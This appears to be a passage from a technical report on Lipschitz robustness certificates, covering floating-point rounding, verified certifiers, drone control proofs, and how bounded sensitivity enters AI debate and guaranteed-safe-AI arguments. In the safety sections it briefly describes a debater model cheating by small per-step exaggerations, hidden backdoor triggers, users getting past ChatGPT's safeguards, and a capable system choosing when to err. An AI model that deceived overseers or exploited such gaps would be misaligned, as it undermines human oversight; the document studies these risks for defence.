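Rounding can also make a computed value fall when the exact value rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In float32, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x goes from 15 to 15.000003.

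Rounding affects a certificate through both the calculation of the certificate and the network itself. Rounding in the calculation is easier to deal with, because an engineer can do that calculation slowly and exactly.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The spectral norms of the weight matrices need the most care. Many programs estimate the norm of a weight matrix M with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM. The estimate, ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, approaches the norm from below.

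Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result, squaring the spectral norm each time. After n steps, it computes the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the square root n times to undo the squaring.

For example, let M have rows (10, 0) and (0, 9), so that its spectral norm is 10. The power method starts from v = (1, 1).

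| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.51 | 13.45 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 11.34 |
| 2 | 9.71 | 10.46 |
| 3 | 9.79 | 10.11 |
| 4 | 9.85 | 10.01 |
| 5 | 9.90 | 10.0002 |

Suppose a network has ten such layers and the engineer stops the power method after two steps. The product of the estimates is then about 25% too low, which makes the claimed radius 34% too large. Stopping Gram iteration early makes the radius too small, but the certificate is still valid. The power method can also fail however long it runs. In this example, the estimate stays at 9 if the method starts from v = (0, 1).

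Gram iteration converges quickly because squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others. For a matrix with 512 rows, 12 steps overestimate the norm by less than 0.1% in exact arithmetic. The entries would soon become enormous, so a program has to rescale and round the matrix at each step. It must also measure the rounding error and add it to the result to keep the result an upper bound.

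### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks the code against a written specification. The certifier works in two stages:

1. It computes an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the lead of each class over each other class. This limit is the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, found by Gram iteration, and the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.
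2. For each prediction, it checks that the lead over every rival exceeds the corresponding limit times the radius ε.

The researchers proved that whenever the program returns "certified", every input within ε of the given one has the same predicted class. The program uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no uncontrolled rounding error. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

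Tobler and colleagues also examined the reference program for GloRo, the training method with the "abstain" class, and found three flaws. A mistake in its power method could make the Lipschitz constants too small. A mistake in the final check could certify inputs that lay exactly on the boundary between classes. Floating-point rounding could also reduce a very small constant to zero, making every prediction look robust at any radius.

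To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers prepared an MNIST network without robustness training. According to GloRo's program, the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images the program had certified. The 98.42% figure was already suspicious, because the best certified accuracy at that radius in the curvature experiments on MNIST was 69.8%.

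For three networks trained normally with GloRo's method, however, the program's results were within 0.3 percentage points of the verified ones. The flaws therefore don't show that published GloRo results are badly wrong. They matter most when a model comes from someone with a reason to exaggerate its robustness.

The verified certifier took 17 minutes to compute the Lipschitz bounds for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, because arithmetic with exact fractions is slow. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. Proving the certifier correct does not improve the network it checks, and the CIFAR-10 network had a certified robust accuracy of only 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, less than half that of the largest LipNeXt model.

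### Including the network's own rounding errors

The Dafny proof assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how much the scores can change, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this overestimate isn't always large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

Murray searched close to the class boundaries of the same three networks and found false certificates for each, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary images with 256 brightness levels found none. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million-fold, while the function in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3, but Murray's search proved 24 of those certificates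 false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, the search proved 370 certificates false (7.9%).

A larger L would not solve the problem, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts the possible rounding errors from the lead. A prediction is certified at radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here L is a Lipschitz bound on the lead in real arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. If the computed lead is 1.5, L = 4 and ε = 0.3, then 1.5 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.3 is left to cover E₁ + E₂.

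The method calculates the error limits layer by layer. Each layer adds a rounding error roughly proportional to its number of inputs, the format's machine precision and the size of the values. Each later layer can magnify this error by a factor of up to its spectral norm. The method also checks that no value can become too large for the format.

The table shows certified robust accuracy for six fully connected networks. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64, a format with 53 binary digits of precision, and used the results to tighten E₁ and E₂.

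| Data | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including it | Including it, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

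Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the length of the input vector relative to the radius. Longer input vectors allow larger values inside the network, and so larger rounding errors, while a small radius goes with small leads. The size of the network is not the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The measurements recover more than half of the CIFAR-10 loss, so much of it comes from pessimistic error limits.

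Murray also computes the spectral norms in float64 instead of exact fractions and adds a proven limit on the resulting error. This reduces the calculation time for the CIFAR-10 network from hours to 19.5 seconds. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory also assumes that the processor rounds after each operation, which specialised hardware may not do.

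### Verifying the code itself

A more direct approach is to give the network's source code to a software verifier, which tries to prove a statement about a program for every possible input. This accounts for the exact rounding in the code. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs, each with a statement that the researchers had labelled true or false. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

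With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. They usually gave no answer, for example because they ran out of time or memory. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The benchmark includes 18 networks made of SLL layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They have two to four inputs and fewer than 2,000 parameters. Each input can vary by up to 0.1 from a central point, so with k inputs the output can rise by at most 0.1·√k. For each network, Manino and colleagues wrote three true statements based on this limit and three false ones that they refuted by testing 10 million random inputs.

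Of these 108 statements, CBMC settled 55 correctly, ESBMC 16 and Pinaka 14. The other five verifiers settled none. Ten of ESBMC's 16 answers were for the smallest networks, whose layers have four neurons. For wider networks it settled only false statements, which a single counterexample can disprove. The labels for the true statements rely on the theorem about real numbers, so they are guaranteed to be correct only if rounding errors never exceed the slack in the bound.

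Verifiers have made uneven progress since then. SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, added the benchmark for 2026, and some verifiers improved. On the full benchmark, ESBMC's 2024 version gave 162 correct answers, its 2025 version gave 231 correct and ten wrong, and its 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. For now, Murray's method is much more practical for networks of useful size, because it bounds the total rounding error without following every operation exactly.

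### Low-precision training

Large models often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Hu and colleagues present stable low-precision training as one of LipNeXt's advantages. Training in low precision is harmless if someone then proves a bound for the finished weights, but the design alone does not prove one.

Suppose an engineer stores an orthogonal matrix with 1,024 rows and columns in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits. Rounding can change each entry by up to one part in 2,048, so the spectral norm could rise from 1 to as much as 1.016. With 64 such matrices in a row, the product of their norms could reach 2.7. The true increase is probably far smaller, because rounding errors mostly cancel, but the engineer still has to rule out the worst case to certify the network. They can do this by converting the stored weights to float64, which represents them exactly, and applying Gram iteration.

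Certification is harder when the network runs in 16 bits. In float16, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, and the certifier that allows for rounding could not certify any input. That certifier's error bounds become useless once a layer has about 2,048 inputs. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in float32, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves extending the theory to this case to future work. In float64, the certifier lost no certificates by allowing for rounding, so running the network in higher precision is a slower but dependable alternative.

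### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a certificate should ask:

- **Which norm does the radius use?** For a CIFAR-10 image, reading a Euclidean radius as a maximum-norm radius would make the guarantee look 55 times as strong.
- **How did the engineer scale the inputs?** Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius measured after this step is four times as large as the radius for the original pixels.
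- **Is the Lipschitz bound global or local?** A radius based on a local bound cannot extend beyond the region that the bound covers.
- **Is it an upper bound or an estimate?** Sampled slopes, CLEVER scores and unfinished power iterations can all be too low, which makes the radius too large.
- **Which arithmetic does the proof cover?** The calculation of the certificate and the network's own execution both need an answer. A proof that covers only the first can still certify a network whose rounding errors change its predictions.
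- **Is the certified model the one in use?** Brau and colleagues define certifiability in terms of a computation on the deployed model. Compressing the weights after certification changes the function, and even the same weights can give different results on another processor or with another software library. When Manino and colleagues translated existing networks into C, they could not reproduce the known violations for 2 of 208 statements.

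## Using the bound in a safety argument

A safety argument starts from facts about a system and concludes that using it will not cause unacceptable harm. A Lipschitz bound can be one of those facts. Engineers already rely on such bounds for controllers with a learned component, and some proposals for overseeing advanced AI depend on similar conditions.

### Landing a drone with a neural network

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a machine's state, compares it with the planned state and corrects for the difference. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes one that lands a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Near the ground, the air under the rotors increases the lift, and a controller that doesn't account for this has difficulty bringing the drone all the way down.

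The researchers trained a ReLU network to predict the extra force from the air. The network has twelve inputs, which describe the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands, and three outputs, one for each component of the force. The controller calculates the force the drone needs, subtracts the prediction and sets the motors to supply the rest. Spectral normalisation keeps the network's Lipschitz bound, L, at a chosen value.

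The bound is needed because the motor commands depend on the predicted force, which itself depends on the motor commands. The controller handles this circularity by using the previous command in the prediction. Let b be the largest factor by which a change in the required force can change the command. If the drone's state stayed fixed, each update would multiply the error in the command by at most b·L. With b·L = 0.5, ten updates would reduce the error about a thousandfold. With b·L above 1, the commands might never settle.

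The bound also enters the proof that the drone follows its planned path. Let s be the velocity error plus Λ times the position error, where Λ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The controller pushes back against s with a force of at least λ·‖s‖. The network's prediction error, which is at most ε, works against this. So does the outdated command, which can change the prediction by at most L times the change in the command since the last update. The proof assumes that this change is at most ρ·‖s‖ for some small ρ. For a drone of mass m, this gives

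m · (rate of change of ‖s‖) ≤ −(λ − L·ρ)·‖s‖ + ε

If λ is greater than L·ρ, the right-hand side is negative whenever ‖s‖ is above ε/(λ − L·ρ), so ‖s‖ shrinks towards that value. The position error then settles to at most

ε / (Λ·(λ − L·ρ))

Suppose ε is 0.4 newtons, λ is 5 newtons per metre per second, and Λ is 2 per second. If L·ρ = 1, the limit on the position error is 5 cm. If L·ρ = 4, it is 20 cm. If L·ρ is 5 or more, the proof gives no limit.

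The assumption about ρ is questionable. It implies that the command cannot change when s is zero, but a drone that follows its path perfectly still has to change its motor speeds. The researchers' justification leads to a small constant limit, δ, on the change. The proof still works with that limit, and the position error settles to at most (ε + L·δ)/(Λ·λ).

### What the flight tests showed

Shi and colleagues used a 1.47 kg drone in a room with 17 motion-tracking cameras. They trained the network on data from one continuous flight of about 350 seconds by an expert pilot. In the first test, they recorded ten flights in which the drone rose to one metre and landed. Without the network, the same controller had a height error of 0.13 m on landing. Adding the network removed this error and reduced sideways drift by as much as 90%.

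In a second test, the drone flew an ellipse that passed low over a table and beyond its edge, where the extra lift suddenly disappears. The researchers collected more data for this test and trained a network that also took the drone's horizontal position as input. The height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m.

The paper also reports that the controller could crash the drone when the network had no spectral normalisation. This supports the case for limiting the Lipschitz constant, but the flight tests can't confirm the guarantee, because ε is the largest prediction error over all states in the operating region and a flight visits only some of them.

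### More recent controllers

*Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (2025) similarly uses a Lipschitz bound, the product of the spectral norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices, to prove that errors stay bounded in a system for legged robots.

A controller's Lipschitz constant can be too small. A controller that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it lets an inverted pendulum fall over. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) therefore starts from a standard linear controller and gives the neural controller a Lipschitz bound equal to or slightly above the linear controller's spectral norm. The bound is 38 for an inverted pendulum, 24 for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and 3 for a unicycle. With a bound of 38, a measurement error of 0.01 can change the command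 by up to 0.38, so the paper recommends filtering the measurements first.

Other methods can work better even for controllers. A common way to use a Lipschitz constant is to check a stability condition at sample points and use the constant to extend the result to the points between them. With ten state variables and 20 points along each, that takes about 10 trillion checks. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, avoid this by calculating ranges of possible values for a whole region at once. Their method needs 2ⁿ checks for n state variables, or 1,024 for their ten-variable quadrotor model. Training the controller and finding a verified region took less than ten minutes.

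These guarantees suit control better than image or text classification. The drone's network has twelve inputs, compared with 3,072 for a small colour image. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can say what a difference of 5 cm means, although they must still choose a scale to combine metres and motor speeds in one distance. The safe set is also easy to specify, for example as a maximum distance from the planned path. The controller keeps correcting errors, so the prediction only has to be roughly right.

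### A Lipschitz condition in AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI on tasks too long for a person to check in full. Two AI models argue about an answer, and a person judges the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that a few human judgements can be enough if the task is not too sensitive to any one of them.

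The safety argument treats the task as a procedure with T steps, some of which require a human judgement. For example, a researcher might combine existing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and at one step a person must judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree, so each question has some probability of being answered "yes".

Let P be the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes", and P′ the same probability with a different set of judges. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if, for every input and every alternative set of judges,

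|P − P′| ≤ K · (the largest difference in the probability of "yes" on any question)

For example, suppose a procedure returns "yes" only if all 100 judgements are "yes", and the real judges always say "yes". If other judges say "yes" 99% of the time, the probability of a final "yes" falls from 100% to 37%. This procedure has a K of 100. A majority vote among 101 independent judges who each say "yes" 90% of the time is much more stable, with a K of about 2.

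In the debate, model A carries out the procedure and states at each step how likely the judges are to say "yes". The two models then choose the step's outcome together, using a random number that neither controls. Model B can challenge one step, and human raters then judge that step alone. For example, if A claimed that 75% of people would see a flaw in a caffeine study, A wins when the share of raters who see one is close enough to 75%.

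The Lipschitz condition limits how much A can change the result by cheating a little at every step. A sample of raters cannot reveal a very small exaggeration, and without the condition, T of them could together change the result. The protocol rejects any claim that differs from the raters' share by 1/(600K) or more. By the definition of K, smaller exaggerations can together change the final probability by only about 1/600.

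By the theorem, the honest side can win with probability at least 3/5, whatever the other side does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability. The number of human judgements grows in proportion to K² and does not depend on T. The honest model's work grows in proportion to K²·T·log T.

The constant factors are large. By the formula in the published protocol, a challenged step needs about 20 million human judgements even when K = 1. The protocol also has a computer-checked proof with different constants, and the work was meant to show how the required effort grows. But the method can't save human effort unless K is much smaller than √T.

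This condition applies to the procedure that the models carry out, not to the models. Neither model needs a small Lipschitz constant, and giving them one wouldn't make the procedure less sensitive to human judgements.

Many real tasks may not meet the condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects most computations to include at least one unstable point. For example, if a debater misstates the problem at the start, everything that follows may be wrong. The institute considers it an open question whether instability matters in practice and how to make unstable procedures stable.

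Replacing debate with a single model doesn't necessarily remove the need for stability. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. In their main alternative, one model proves its answer to a verifier, but the answer must stay the same when a small share of the human judgements change. This stability lets the verifier check a sample of the judgements instead of all of them. To make a task more stable, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Their other method doesn't require stability, but it needs the source of the answers to have a simple algebraic form, which human judgement has no obvious reason to have.

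### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Its co-authors include Christian Szegedy, whose group computed the AlexNet bound in the first section.

The main argument for using a bound is that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger and is extremely hard to find. Even good test results are reliable only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low, but other drivers may start to behave differently around such cars.

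Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

A Lipschitz bound could help the verifier, since it limits how much the network's outputs can change when its inputs change by a given amount. But showing that nobody gets hurt also requires the world model, which connects those outputs to their consequences.

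Critics have focused on the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that a proof can only be about a simplified representation of the world. Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered its software but not the physical landing. He also argues that any guarantees would cover only short periods.

A world model can leave out detail and still be correct. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup controller when the measurements contradict the model. Then a guarantee for the next few moments is useful, because the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover.

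This works well for a drone, since an engineer can find a cautious upper limit on the force of the wind. It is much harder for a system that talks to people. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asks how anyone could build a similarly cautious model of human psychology. A model that allows people to react in any way would be correct, but it would prove nothing useful. Similarly, the transformer bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but rules out almost nothing.

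UK AISI also thinks full formal verification may be too hard. It instead hopes to prove that training produces an honest system, given enough data, computing power and other resources. Such a proof would probably still allow a small share of errors, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to choose when they happen.

### Objections to relying on bounded sensitivity

As the second section explained, a certified prediction can still be wrong. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* makes the same point about goals, noting that a perfectly robust system is still dangerous if its objective conflicts with human values. Certificates do let one human check cover many inputs. If a person confirms the predicted label of an image, and the correct label is the same throughout the certified ball, then the prediction is correct for every image in the ball. But this only works where people can recognise the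 correct answer, so it doesn't help with an objective that nobody knows how to check.

Two inputs can also be close together but have different correct answers. Drawing a bar across the top of an open handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9. If the bar raises five black pixels to 70% brightness, it moves the image by √5 × 0.7, or about 1.57. A classifier with a certified radius of 1.58 must still classify the altered image as a 4. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) called this error excessive invariance and showed that it affects classifiers with certified robustness. The best remedy is to choose a distance measure and a radius within which the correct answer cannot change. This is often possible for a machine with physical inputs but rarely for text.

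The most dangerous inputs may be far from all the training data, where the error bound is weakest. The drone's training data covered vertical speeds between −1 and 1 metre per second. Suppose the Lipschitz constants of the network and the true force add up to 2 newtons per metre per second. If the drone descends at 2 metres per second, the possible prediction error grows by 2 newtons, about 14% of the drone's weight. An engineer can have the drone measure its distance from the training data and switch to a backup controller when the bound gets too large. A chatbot is harder to protect this way, since people constantly send it new kinds of text. A small Lipschitz constant also wouldn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is far from every tested input.

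Finally, harm can build up over many small changes that are each within the limit. Suppose every step adds an error of up to 0.01, and the system multiplies the existing error by c. If c is 1, the error can reach 10 after 1,000 steps. If c is 1.1, it can exceed 1,000 after only 100 steps. If c is 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, because each step shrinks the existing error by a tenth. A controller can therefore be safe over long periods when c is below 1, but c has to describe the controller and the machine together, not just the network. For harms that nothing corrects, such as money an AI agent has already spent, a limit on the total is more useful than a limit on each step.

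### A worked safety argument

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a drone like the one in Neural Lander can land safely indoors, meaning that its position error settles below 10 cm during a slow vertical landing from one metre. The mass used below is the real drone's, but the other values are invented for illustration.

The engineer first needs a limit on the prediction error throughout the operating region. If all twelve inputs could vary freely from 0 to 1 after scaling, the engineer would need at least 750 billion recorded states to have one within 0.1 of every possible state. In a slow vertical landing, only the height, the vertical speed and the overall motor command vary much. A grid with 11 values of each, or 1,331 states, has a point within 0.08 of every combination. If each of the other nine quantities stays within 0.02 of its recorded value, they together contribute a distance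 of at most 0.06. The total distance is then at most √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.1.

| Premise | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound of the network on the drone | 1 newton per scaled unit | Proven from the stored weights |
| Prediction error at the recorded states, including measurement error | At most 0.1 newtons | Measured |
| Distance from any state in the operating region to a recorded state | At most 0.1 | Proven from the grid |
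| The drone stays in the operating region | – | Assumed, and monitored in flight |
| Lipschitz constant of the true air force | At most 2 newtons per scaled unit | Assumed |
| The air force depends only on the twelve inputs | – | Assumed |
| Change in the motor command between updates | At most 0.1 | Measured in earlier flights, assumed for new ones |
| Force produced by each motor command | Matches the controller's settings | Measured on a test bench |
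| The drone tilts as the controller asks | – | Assumed |
| The stability result, given the other premises | λ = 5, Λ = 2 | Proven |
| An error below 10 cm is harmless | – | Assumed, with the landing area kept clear |

The error bound from the second section limits the prediction error to 0.1 + (1 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4 newtons. The outdated motor command adds at most 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 newtons. The position error therefore settles to at most (0.4 + 0.1)/(2 × 5) = 0.05 m, half the allowed distance.

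The engineer can now see how wrong the least certain premise can be before the argument fails. If the Lipschitz constant of the true air force is 7 instead of 2, the prediction error can reach 0.9 newtons and the position error can reach exactly 10 cm, and any larger constant breaks the argument. The constant could easily exceed 7 at the edge of a table, where the lift changes over a very short distance, so the proof shouldn't be used there.

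The force from the air may also depend on more than the current inputs. Air that the rotors pushed down a moment earlier can still be swirling under the drone, so the drone may experience different forces in the same state. Repeated measurements at the same state would reveal some of this variation, and the engineer would have to add it to the 0.1 newtons of measured error.

The drone can check these assumptions as it flies. Shi and colleagues calculated the true aerodynamic force for their training data from the drone's acceleration, weight and motor thrust. The drone can repeat this calculation during a landing and compare the result with the predicted force. If the difference approaches 0.9 newtons, the drone can stop descending and climb. The check can only detect an error that is already happening, so the drone must start to climb while it is still high enough to recover.
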